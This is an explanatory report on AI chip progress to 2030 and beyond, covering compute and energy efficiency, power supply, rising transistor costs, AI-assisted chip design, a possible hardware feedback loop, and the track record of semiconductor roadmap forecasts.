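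A 5.4-fold increase in compute adds 0.28 units of capability, a fifth of what compute adds over five years on the present trend. Almost all further progress would have to come from better algorithms, and the lack of compute would slow their development too.

A developer in this position could gain some efficiency by buying more chips for the site and running them at a lower voltage and clock speed.

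As of 2025, the power needed to train leading models was doubling each year. Combined with a 1.4-fold annual gain in efficiency, this gives 2.8-fold annual growth in compute, well short of the 5-fold growth to be explained. Longer training runs can explain part of the remaining factor of 1.8. Shorter number formats can too, since the efficiency trend compares chips at 16 bits and so leaves out gains from shorter formats. Neither trend can continue indefinitely, because a run that lasts more than a year risks being out of date when it finishes, and number formats can be halved only a few more times.

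Epoch estimates that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power used in AI data centres, and Nvidia's plan for a 100-megawatt Rubin site implies at least 72 percent. If GPUs became 5.4 times as efficient while all other equipment used as much energy per operation as before, the site would become only 1.5 times as efficient at the lower share and 2.4 times at the higher one. The actual gain would be larger because chips that give off less heat need less cooling, but networks and memory have to improve too.

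### Longer reasoning, more agents and smaller devices

Developers can also use extra operations to run models. A reasoning model that writes more intermediate steps usually gives better answers to hard questions. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, notes that some recent models keep improving even when they use more compute on a task than they ever did in training. Cheaper operations raise these models' performance without retraining. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Both longer reasoning and better training methods contributed to this rise.

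More efficient chips also let a company run more agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. A site that can do 5.4 times as many operations per joule can run about 5.4 times as many agents on the same power, provided memory keeps up, or let each one work through 5.4 times as many steps. Demand has recently grown much faster than chips have improved. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026, while chip performance per dollar takes 1.7 years to double.

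Phones and laptops come close to the fixed-power case, because batteries and heat limit them to a few watts or tens of watts. A phone model with 3 billion 8-bit parameters uses about 0.12 joules to read them from memory for each token, at 5 picojoules per bit. At 3 watts, it can generate at most 25 tokens a second. Since reading memory uses most of the energy, more energy-efficient arithmetic would help little. Smaller and better-trained models help more. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less. One year of chip progress could not close that gap, so most of the improvement comes from algorithms and data.

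### Why efficient chips have not cut energy use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for cheaper steam power. Economists call this increase in use a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when it is large enough to raise total consumption.

AI's energy use has risen despite better chips. The power capacity of AI data centres reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. In Axios' *Nvidia's race to outpace physics*, Nvidia's head of sustainability, Josh Parker, says that AI's total energy use grows every year and that the company expects this to continue. If the computing power of newly sold chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the electricity they draw still grows about 1.8-fold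 a year.

Efficiency gains can hardly explain the 2.5-fold increase in demand. Five years of electricity for an H100 costs only about a tenth as much as the chip, so a 40 percent gain in efficiency lowers the combined cost by less than 3 percent. Lower chip prices per operation, more capable models and investors' willingness to pay for growth are stronger causes. Energy use would probably have risen even faster without efficient chips.

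The rebound is much stronger where power is scarce. A company that cannot get more electricity for a site will use every gain in efficiency to run more computation, so the site's consumption will stay the same. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says energy limits how much intelligence the industry can produce. Nvidia benefits from this view because it gives customers a reason to replace chips that still work.

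### Power supply to 2030

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, describes AI's path to 2030 as uncertain. It says that current trends are consistent with continued improvement, and that developers are betting on computing power and have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Progress could instead slow or level off, and the report's summary gives energy and data, but not chips, as examples of possible bottlenecks. Progress could also accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

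Other evidence on power is mixed. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, and developers can build gigawatt-scale sites in about two years. In a December 2025 newsletter, Epoch argued that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think. But plans are far ahead of construction. OpenAI's Stargate project aims for more than 9 gigawatts by 2029, and it had 0.3 gigawatts in operation in April 2026.

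Even if the largest site's electrical power keeps growing at this pace and chips become 40 percent more efficient each year, the largest site's computing power would grow only 3.2-fold a year. To keep training compute growing 5-fold a year, developers would have to train for longer, use shorter number formats or link several sites. Epoch has outlined a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

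## Is chip progress getting harder, and could AI speed it up?

Chip progress is getting harder by most measures. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, and transistors have stopped getting cheaper. AI already shortens some steps of chip design, but physical work takes up much of the time between an idea and a factory running at full output. Even if thinking took no time, a new manufacturing process would probably still take two to three and a half years, compared with about six now.

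### Eighteen times as many researchers

The standard measurement comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define

research productivity = growth rate of transistors per chip ÷ effective number of researchers

The growth rate has stayed near 35 percent a year, which with continuous compounding means a doubling every two years. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing annual spending on semiconductor research by a researcher's wage, so money spent on equipment and test wafers is counted as researchers too. This number has risen more than 18-fold since the early 1970s. Growth has not sped up, so productivity has fallen by the same factor. Over the 43 years to 2014, the number of researchers rose by about 7 percent a year and productivity halved every ten years.

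Semiconductor researchers work on leakage, power and reliability as well as transistor density, and a measure based on density leaves out that other work. What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* acknowledges this but argues that it probably doesn't overturn the conclusion that research productivity has fallen. For productivity to have stayed constant, the share of research aimed at density would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015. The share likely did fall, given how much work went into power once voltages stopped falling, but probably not by that much.

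Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the baseline instead. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense, and the next doubling had to add as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it took more people. Standard growth models allow for that, but they also assume that researchers make up the difference because they have better computers and more knowledge to build on. In Bloom and colleagues' data, those gains are not enough. Each doubling has needed about 14 percent more research effort than the one before, whether or not "harder" is the right word for that.

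Density has grown more slowly since then. TSMC's A14, due about three years after N2, will have 1.23 times its logic density, an increase of 7 percent a year. Transistor counts in Nvidia's GPUs have still kept up with Moore's law, rising 36 percent a year from 80 billion in Hopper to 336 billion in Rubin. About half of that growth came from putting two dies in each package instead of one, and the second die costs as much to make as the first.

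### What a transistor costs

Each new process used to make transistors cheaper. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports Google's finding that the cost per transistor has been roughly flat since the 28-nanometre node of 2012. That cost now seems to be rising. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make at TSMC's N5 node and will cost about $11 at A16. Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures.

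As a rough check, the table divides reported wafer prices by TSMC's whole-chip density gains. HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* gives $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, about $30,000 for N2 and up to $45,000 for A16, compared with under $5,000 for a wafer ten years earlier. PhoneArena reports a lower price for N2, $22,000 to $24,000.

| Process | Price per wafer | Density relative to N3E | Cost per transistor relative to N3E |
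|---|---|---|---|
| N3E | $20,000 | 1 | 1 |
| N2P, lower report | $22,000–24,000 | 1.15 | 0.96–1.04 |
| N2P, higher report | $30,000 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| A16 | $45,000 | 1.23–1.27 | 1.8 |

Whether transistors got more expensive at N2 therefore depends on which report is right. At A16 they will get more expensive whichever report is right, unless TSMC charges much less than HWCooling expects.

So far this has had little effect on what AI developers pay. At Bajarin's N5 figure, the 80 billion transistors of an H100 cost about $430 to make, less than 2 percent of the chip's $26,000 price. Memory, packaging and Nvidia's margin account for far more of the price. A GPU with as many transistors as Rubin would contain about $3,700 of silicon at the A16 figure, so manufacturing costs will matter more, especially if competition cuts margins. Buyers who are short of electricity may accept the higher cost,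 since A16 should need about half as much power as N3E for the same work.

Most of the increase comes from factories and machines. Bajarin puts the capital cost of producing 50,000 wafers a month at $16 billion for N5 and $28 to $30 billion for N2 and A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition, but they can reuse much less now because nanosheets and backside power need different tools.

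According to *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), early EUV machines cost €100 to €120 million, later ones cost €140 to €170 million, and high-NA machines cost more than €350 million. The current standard model prints 220 wafers an hour, a third more than its predecessors, so its price could rise by a third without making each exposure more expensive. The consultancy Simon-Kucher expects the generation after high-NA to cost more than $700 million per machine in the early 2030s.

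Few companies can afford this. Simon-Kucher counts a dozen manufacturers at the leading edge in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Time is another barrier. In July 2026 TSMC said it takes five to seven years to bring a new process from development to high volume. Building a factory takes two to three of those years, and another one to two years follow, according to remarks by C.C. Wei quoted by SemiWiki.

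### How AI spending pushes the other way

Bajarin argues that without AI, rising costs would have drastically slowed or even paused progress at the leading edge. AI buyers care about the revenue a whole system can earn, so they will pay more for each transistor. High-performance computing, which includes AI, supplied 68 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *台积电第三季度净利润创新高* (2026). In July, TSMC raised its capital budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. It is building 13 factories in Taiwan and has committed $265 billion to Arizona. ASML plans to build 65 EUV machines in 2026, about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

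Most of this money is spent on manufacturing capacity. In the second quarter TSMC invested $15.7 billion in factories and equipment, while its operating expenses, which include research, were about $3.1 billion, or 7.8 percent of revenue. But research budgets tend to grow with sales. If TSMC's research budget grew by 40 percent in a year, roughly as fast as its revenue, and wages stayed the same, the increase would equal five years of growth in research effort at the historical rate. In practice, experienced process engineers are scarce, so some of the money would go to higher pay.

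TSMC pays for its factories from current earnings, so a fall in chip shares would not by itself stop it from building. In the second quarter its operations brought in NT$783 billion, and it invested NT$496 billion. It would have to cut back if falling share prices led its customers to build fewer data centres and order fewer chips.

In October 2026 TSMC kept its investment plan but was cautious about 2027, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC has record profit of NT$ 763 billion in the 3rd quarter* (2026). Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but isn't sure whether it will dip before then. He discounts customers' forecasts of their needs because they add up to too much, and TSMC checks the progress of data-centre construction to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

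Lead times would delay the effects of a slump. A14 already has working test chips, and ASML has sold nearly all its standard EUV output for 2027. Cuts made in 2027 would therefore mostly affect factories and processes due around 2030 or later.

### What AI does in chip design today

Layout is one of the longest-running uses of AI in chip design. A large chip contains hundreds of big blocks called macros, mostly memory arrays, and their positions determine how long the wires between them are. Google's AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time, as if making moves in a board game. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the method and reported layouts at least as good as those of human experts. Tom's Hardware reports that Google has since used AlphaChip for three generations of TPUs.

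Critics compare Google's reinforcement learning method with other software instead of with people. A later revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) tested the trained version that Google released in August 2024 against simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and becomes less likely over time to accept ones that make it worse. On a design with 532 macros, annealing produced better layouts in a fraction of the time and with less computing power.

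AlphaChip's developers respond in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that their code is public and that a second team at Google replicated the results twice, the second time with its own implementation. This is good evidence that the method works as they described, and Google's use of it shows that the layouts are good enough for real chips. Neither shows that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software, and outsiders can't test this on Google's confidential designs. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) notes that AlphaChip also learns inefficiently from its attempts. The paper favours learning what makes a good layout from experts' layouts.

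Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests select the best, contributed to a TPU in 2025. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used in matrix multiplication. According to Google, tools used later in the design process found the same saving independently, so the change mainly shows that AlphaEvolve can improve a circuit experts had already optimised.

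AI agents can now carry a small chip design through every step. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave an agent a 219-word specification for a simple processor. In 12 hours it wrote the circuit description, tested it against a reference simulator, fixed the errors it found and produced a complete layout. The processor runs at 1.48 gigahertz in simulation, a little below the specified 1.6, and is about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The design uses a research model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory offers. *CHIA* (2026) cites a follow-up in which the same team's agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours.

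In *ChipOmni* (November 2026), an agent went further and combined a processor with memory and several peripherals, again starting from a plain-language description and working without human help. The layout has 224,181 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers use to build larger ones, and it passed the usual checks for timing and manufacturing rules. At about ten transistors per cell, that is some 2 million transistors, compared with 168 billion on one of Rubin's dies.

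Larger chips are harder to design mainly because they are harder to check. Krishna and colleagues write that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months to bring to market, and that verification is often estimated at more than half of the spending. A mistake can cost tens of millions of dollars because the factory must make the chip again. Their agent ran test programs, but such tests cannot cover every state of a chip with billions of transistors.

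OpenAI's Jalapeño, an accelerator for running language models, is the best evidence from a commercial chip. OpenAI says that it and its partner Broadcom took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory, and that its own models sped up part of the work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team members. They benchmarked the chip and judged it industry-leading, which is rare for a first attempt.

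A design of this kind normally takes 18 to 24 months, according to Tom's Hardware. Jalapeño took 2 to 8 months less, counting from the first hiring. It is unclear how much of this saving came from AI, because Broadcom also reuses large parts of its earlier chips.

Single tasks show bigger gains. Nvidia says that AI now adapts the company's library of standard cells to a new process in one night, a job that used to take ten months, according to SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*. The task suits AI because software can check each cell automatically. Nvidia also runs two of the main verification programs 1.5 times as fast on its new Vera processors, as SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia is putting its Vera CPUs to work alongside AI agents* (2026) reports. Dally would like a model to design a new GPU on its own in a couple of days, but the company is still far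 from that, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*.

### Lithography and materials

AI is also used in chip manufacturing. Printed features are often smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so corners come out rounded and lines too short. Engineers distort the pattern on the mask to compensate, and working out the distortions for a whole chip takes an enormous amount of computation. Nvidia said in 2023 that its cuLitho software made this about 40 times faster by using GPUs, cutting the time for one mask from two weeks to one night. In 2024 it said that a neural network that proposes a nearly correct mask had doubled that speed, so most of the total gain came from faster hardware rather than AI.

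AI can search far more candidate materials than laboratories can make. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted about 380,000 stable crystals in 2023. But a chipmaker also needs a material that forms an even film across a whole wafer, makes good contact with metal and survives later manufacturing steps. Molybdenum disulfide is easily stable enough, but researchers have spent more than a decade working on the other requirements.

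### The case for a feedback loop

Forethought argues that AI could speed up its own progress by improving chips. AI systems would take over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips would let developers run more and better AI systems, which would improve chips faster still. Forethought distinguishes this feedback loop from one in which AI improves software and another in which AI and robots build more factories. It expects physical limits to end the chip loop, and says diminishing returns could slow it long before then.

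Bloom and colleagues' data support this argument more than one might expect. Each doubling of density has needed 14 percent more research effort than the last. If chips that were twice as good let companies run twice as many AI researchers, effort would rise by 100 percent per doubling, and each doubling would come sooner than the one before.

But the measure of effort includes equipment and test wafers, which more AI researchers would not supply. If thinking and experiments each took half of the research time, even instant thinking would at most double the speed of research. Recent doublings of density have also saved less energy than most of those in Bloom and colleagues' data, so the AI systems would gain less from each one.

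### Which stages can thinking shorten?

Chip design is almost entirely thinking and calculation, so AI could cut the time it takes from years to days if it became good enough at checking its own work. Simulation could also replace some experiments. Physicists can calculate how electrons move through a known structure, but predicting how a plasma will etch a billion holes or where stray particles will land is much harder. Engineers usually have to make billions of transistors to find a fault that affects one in a billion.

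Wafer processing takes a fairly fixed time. A leading chip needs about 80 patterned layers, and at a typical 1.2 days per layer, a wafer spends about 96 days in the factory. An urgent batch can skip the queues between machines, but growing the films and heating and cooling the wafers still take time.

Reliability tests already compress time. Engineers run chips hot so that they age faster, by a factor of

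exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

where E is the energy barrier of the ageing process, k is Boltzmann's constant, and T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin. With a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a chip at 125 °C ages 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C. The standard test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then represents about nine years of use. A hotter test would be shorter, but it could cause failures that never happen in normal use and so give the wrong answer.

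New machines take the longest to put into use. ASML and Intel finished installing the first commercial high-NA system in 2024. Intel first used the technology in high-volume production in 2026, as described in ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product*, and then only on selected layers of an existing process. Larger masks could raise these machines' output by 40 percent, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). TSMC's switch to them will take until 2033.

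### One chip generation with instant thinking

The next table estimates how many months a new chip takes on an existing manufacturing process. The durations are illustrative, but today's total matches the top of Krishna and colleagues' range.

| Step | Today | With instant thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Design and checking | 18 | 0 |
| First wafers | 4 | 4 |
| Packaging and testing | 3 | 2 |
| Corrections and new wafers | 4 | 0 |
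| Reliability tests | 2 | 2 |
| First production wafers and packaging | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 36 | 13 |

Jalapeño's schedule supports the last column. According to Shan and colleagues, the design went to the factory in late 2025, and OpenAI planned to start using the chips about a year later, in late 2026. The column is based on AI getting the design right the first time. One round of corrections would add about four months.

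Suppose that developing a new chipmaking process now takes nine rounds of experiments, each with three months of wafer processing and one month of analysis and planning. Suppose also that construction of the factory starts after two years, once engineers have settled the main features of the process. If AI made the analysis and planning instant, development would take 27 months instead of 36. If it also chose better experiments, five rounds might be enough, and development would take 15 months.

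| Step (months) | Today | Instant thinking, new factory | Instant thinking, existing factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the process | 36 | 15 | 15 |
| Building the factory | 30, from month 24 | 30, from the start | 0 |
| Raising output | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Total, allowing for overlap | 72 | 42 | 27 |

If a new factory is needed, construction takes longer than development, so choosing better experiments would save no time. The last column is optimistic because even an existing factory would need new tools, and ASML's tools are nearly sold out. Robots could speed up construction, but Forethought counts that as part of its production loop.

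TSMC can introduce a new process every year or so, even though each takes about six years to develop, because it works on several at once. Its roadmap implies that transistor efficiency will improve by at most 18 percent a year. If the pace of new processes rises in proportion to the time saved, and each brings the same gain as before, that figure would rise to 33 percent with new factories and 56 percent with existing ones. This would be a large improvement, though not an explosive one, given that the efficiency of AI chips has recently grown 40 percent a year from all sources combined. The speedup would take several years to begin because the processes due by 2029 are already well into development.

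AI systems also benefit from new chips only once those chips do much of the world's AI computing. Blackwell took more than a year after its launch to account for 79 percent of spending on AI chips, and the older chips stayed in use. If we add a year for adoption to the 13 months above, one cycle of the loop would take about two years even if design were instant. A better algorithm can go into use within days, so a software loop could run many times before the first chips designed this way made much difference.

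## How reliable are forecasts of chip progress?

Chip forecasters have usually named the right devices but expected them too soon. They greatly overestimated clock speed, and some later overestimated density. Several underestimated how much performance AI developers would get from a chip, because designers found improvements that had little to do with smaller transistors. Forecast dates have been fairly reliable two or three years ahead, but those for the late 2030s have moved back by as much as five years since 2022.

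### Moore's record

Moore's forecasts of the number of components on a chip did well. His 1965 projection held for its ten years, and his 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years held for about four decades. More recent growth varies by chip. An Intel desktop processor from 2011 had 1.1 billion transistors, and a recent one has just under 18 billion, which is four doublings in about 13 years, or one every 3.2 years. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* concludes from the same two processors that the doubling continues, but the pace is slower than Moore forecast. Nvidia's GPUs have kept to the two-year pace, partly by adding a second die.

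Moore's original argument was about cost, and that was the first part to fail, when the cost per transistor stopped falling around 2012. A forecaster who used Moore's law to predict cheaper transistors would have been wrong for more than a decade, although a forecast of transistor counts alone would have been nearly right.

### What the industry expected

From the late 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published a joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it in 2016. The 2001 edition of the ITRS forecast that chips in 2016 would have a clock speed of 28.8 gigahertz, a supply voltage of 0.4 volts and gates 9 nanometres long.

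All three numbers were based on the assumption that transistors would keep improving much as they had in the 1990s. The voltage error matters most for energy use. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* notes that operating voltages have not dropped below 0.7 volts. By the CV² rule, a circuit at 0.7 volts uses three times as much energy per switching event as it would at 0.4 volts.

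Forecasts of leakage were too pessimistic. Some engineers feared that leakage would overtake switching power, but it did not, partly because designers stopped lowering the voltage.

Forecasts of new devices were more accurate about what the industry would adopt than about when. According to HPCwire, the ITRS expected the industry to move from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors, and possibly to vertical nanowires, in about 2019. Samsung switched to gate-all-around transistors in 2022 and TSMC did so in late 2025, but no leading manufacturer has adopted vertical nanowires.

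In 2001 Intel and its partners hoped to use EUV lithography in production by the middle of that decade, but volume production began only in 2018 and 2019. Forecasts improved once working machines existed. In 2017 imec said that the industry ideally needed EUV at the 10-nanometre node but would more realistically have it for 7 nanometres. EIS's *Imec sees five semiconductor trends for the 20s decade* (2020) confirms that EUV arrived at 7 nanometres.

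In 2023 imec expected high-NA lithography machines to be used in high-volume manufacturing in 2025 or 2026. Intel began using one for selected layers in 2026, but TSMC will wait until 2030, so the same forecast for the whole industry would have been several years too early.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed in 2016 (ITRS, 2001) | 28.8 GHz | about 4 GHz |
| Supply voltage in 2016 (ITRS, 2001) | 0.4 V | about 0.7 V |
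| Gate length in 2016 (ITRS, 2001) | 9 nm | still about 15 nm in 2026 |
| Gate-all-around transistors (ITRS, about 2015) | 2019 | 2022 at Samsung, 2025 at TSMC |
| EUV in production (imec, 2017) | 7 nm node | 7 nm node |
| High-NA EUV in production (imec, 2023) | 2025–2026 | 2026 at Intel, 2030 planned at TSMC |

### The end of shrinking, several times over

Four forecasts made between 2015 and 2026 each put the end of transistor scaling four to ten years away. The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015, predicted that gates would shrink until 2021 and then stay at 10 nanometres. In 2020 imec's head of CMOS technology, Sri Samavedam, expected density to roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years, according to EIS. The 2022 edition of the IRDS, which Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* quotes, expected the shrinking of basic dimensions to "slow down and saturate around 2028".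 On imec's 2026 roadmap, the distance between gates stops falling in about 2030.

Such warnings are not always wrong. Gates stopped shrinking at a greater length than the ITRS expected. Density has also fallen well short of Samavedam's forecast. Doubling every two years would have raised it 6.7-fold between TSMC's N5 in 2020 and N2 in late 2025, but TSMC's stated gains for logic multiply to about 1.9-fold.

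Progress continued because manufacturers changed what they were improving. For example, a paper from 2000, included in Epoch AI's survey of physical limits, put the minimum thickness of a silicon dioxide gate insulator at 1.3 nanometres. Manufacturers did stop thinning it at just over 1 nanometre. But the limit applied only to silicon dioxide, so they switched to materials that give the gate the same control with a thicker film.

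### imec's roadmap to 2041

The most detailed public forecast is imec's roadmap. Its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented a new edition in May 2026. The next table combines *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) with TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The "A" in a node's name stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre, so A7 is the "0.7-nanometre" node. The gate pitch multiplied by the cell height is the area of a slice of a logic cell one gate pitch wide.

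| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height | Area relative to N2 | Transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 nm | 1 | Nanosheet |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 nm | 0.82 | Nanosheet |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 | 5.5 tracks | – | Nanosheet |
| A7 | about 2033 | 42 | 4.5 tracks, fewer with CFETs | – | First possible CFET |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 nm | 0.42 | CFET |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 nm | 0.31 | CFET |
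| A2 | about 2041 | – | – | – | CFET with 2D channels |

Cells become 1.22 times as dense from N2 to A14, close to the 1.23 that TSMC gives for its own A14. Over the 12 years to A3, density rises 3.2-fold, or about 10 percent a year. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would give a 64-fold rise. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, since the gate pitch falls by less than a fifth.

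The rest of the roadmap is about wiring and memory. Signal wires join the power wires on the back of the chip from A14. imec also expects designers to split a processor into stacked layers, each made on the process that suits it, so that only the densest logic needs the most expensive node. The interposer under the chips gains transistors, optical links and eventually cache. Its memory density rises from about 40 megabits per square millimetre at N2 to 300 at A2, or 14 percent a year. If that happens, on-package memory will improve faster than logic density, which would help AI chips that spend most of their time waiting for data.

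### How far the dates have moved

Comparing imec's roadmap with earlier editions shows how much its dates have changed. The first column below combines imec's 2023 statement with two Tom's Hardware articles, one on the same edition and the other, *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, on the 2022 edition. The 2025 dates come from PC Gamer. The last column comes from Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*, which describes another recent version.

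| Node | 2022–2023 editions | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Mujtaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | 2028 | 2029 | about 2030 | 2031 |
| A7 | 2030 | 2031 | about 2033 | 2034 |
| A2 | 2036 | 2037 | about 2041 | 2043 |

Between 2022 and 2026, the forecast dates slipped by two years for A10, three for A7 and five for A2. A2 was 14 years away in the 2022 forecast and is 15 years away in the 2026 one. The dates slipped because the interval between nodes grew from two years to two and a half, and the delay adds up over many nodes. Mujtaba's dates follow from a three-year interval.

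Imec has barely changed its target sizes but has allowed more time to reach them. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* reports that the earlier roadmap placed wires 12 to 16 nanometres apart in CFET circuits, and the 2026 edition gives the same range for the A3 node.

The expected date for CFETs has slipped less than the dates for the named nodes. The roadmap's 2022 edition expected CFETs around 2032, and the current one has them at A7, around 2033, with some doubt about whether A7 will use them. (Tom's Hardware's 2023 article puts them at A5 in one place and A10 in another.) But imec's chief executive doesn't expect commercial CFETs until 2036. A possible explanation, from Mujtaba, is that the roadmap's years mark the end of development, not the start of production, though the years for N2 and A14 match TSMC's production dates. For nodes that no manufacturer has scheduled,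 adding two or three years to the roadmap's date gives a safer estimate.

### When do 2D channels arrive?

Published dates for adopting 2D materials range from the early 2030s to 2043, mostly because they refer to different nodes and types of device. In *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* (2025), imec plans to use 2D materials first in simple flat transistors at the A7 node, for uses such as power switches and voltage regulators, and then in memory layers at A3. They would replace silicon in the fast logic transistors only at A2.

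The 2026 version of the roadmap implies simple 2D devices from about 2033 and 2D logic from about 2041. PC Gamer's 2037 and Mujtaba's 2043 are both dates for A2, but they come from different versions of the roadmap. The logic date is the one that matters for AI chips, and it is after 2035 in every version.

### A roadmap is partly a plan

Manufacturers compete, but they buy much of the same equipment from a few suppliers, and research on a new tool can start a decade before a factory uses it. ASML, one of these suppliers, cannot develop a machine around a single customer's expectations for future chips. Semiconductor Engineering reports that more than 500 engineers from the major chip companies work at imec as guests, because the industry needs reasonable agreement on where to go next. In *Moore's Law* (2016), William Holt of Intel likewise describes Moore's law as the industry's "guiding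 principle" for 50 years.

Forecasts of near-term dates tend to be accurate partly because the industry plans around them. If everyone expects A14 in 2028, the suppliers of masks, chemicals and design software aim for 2028, and a company that falls behind loses customers.

Roadmap targets for distant dates tend to be optimistic. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) coloured a number red where nobody yet knew how to manufacture what it required. These numbers described what the industry would need to stay on trend, so reading them as predictions was risky. Some newer documents openly set goals. Chen and colleagues define success as a thousandfold gain in the efficiency of AI training and inference within ten years, which means doubling it every year. That target includes better algorithms as well as better chips, and it gives little information about what will happen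 without a large effort.

### Which forecasting methods have worked?

The simplest way to forecast chip progress is to extend the past trend, and other methods have struggled to predict price-performance more accurately. Extending the trend works as long as new sources of improvement replace those that run out, but it can't show when few replacements are left. Recent AI chips improved by using shorter number formats and dedicated matrix circuits, and both of these sources are partly used up.

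Epoch AI tried in 2022 to do better by modelling what a GPU is made of. Its model used data on 1,948 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that two features explained 95 percent of the variation in performance:

log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

For the H100, with 16,896 cores and a "4-nanometre" process, this gives 52 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, compared with an actual figure of 67 trillion. Epoch then projected core count and process size into the future. It assumed that process size would stop shrinking at a limit whose median was 1.5 nanometres, and that core counts would stop growing once each core had too few transistors. In the median case, shrinking ended in 2030 and all progress ended in 2033, at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second.

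The forecast of 32-bit speed looks reasonable so far. Nvidia lists 130 trillion 32-bit operations a second for Rubin, which is inside the predicted range but below the 190 trillion implied by the model's doubling time of 2.7 years. As a guide to AI hardware, though, the forecast was out of date almost immediately because it left out the matrix units. With those units, the H100 performed 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the year of the forecast, and Rubin's 8-bit rate is 17.5 times the top of the predicted range. Between Hopper and Rubin, the number of transistors grew 4.2-fold but 32-bit speed grew only 1.9-fold, because Nvidia used the new transistors for other purposes.

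The model also treated node names as sizes. By name, A14 will pass the median limit in 2028, but its gates will be 45 nanometres apart and nothing in physics ends there. Oddly, the forecast date agrees with imec's, since the gate pitch levels off in about 2030, for reasons that have to do with contacts and leakage. (Epoch's accompanying figure of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar is a slip. A GPU at the predicted speeds would perform that many in three years, so the figure per dollar is thousands of times lower.)

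Physical limits are more useful for ruling out gains than for predicting when progress will stop. At the recent pace of improvement, moving from the low end to the high end of Ho and colleagues' range for the CMOS efficiency ceiling would take about nine years, even without counting uncertainty in their inputs. Such estimates also apply to only one kind of technology, as the 1.3-nanometre limit applied only to silicon dioxide.

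Experts who build chipmaking equipment give the most reliable forecasts for the next two or three years, because they can see what is already in development. Their longer-term forecasts are optimistic, as plans usually are. It is probably most sensible to use manufacturers' near-term dates, assume their later dates will slip, and estimate gains in AI performance separately from gains in transistors.

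### Hardware in AI forecasts

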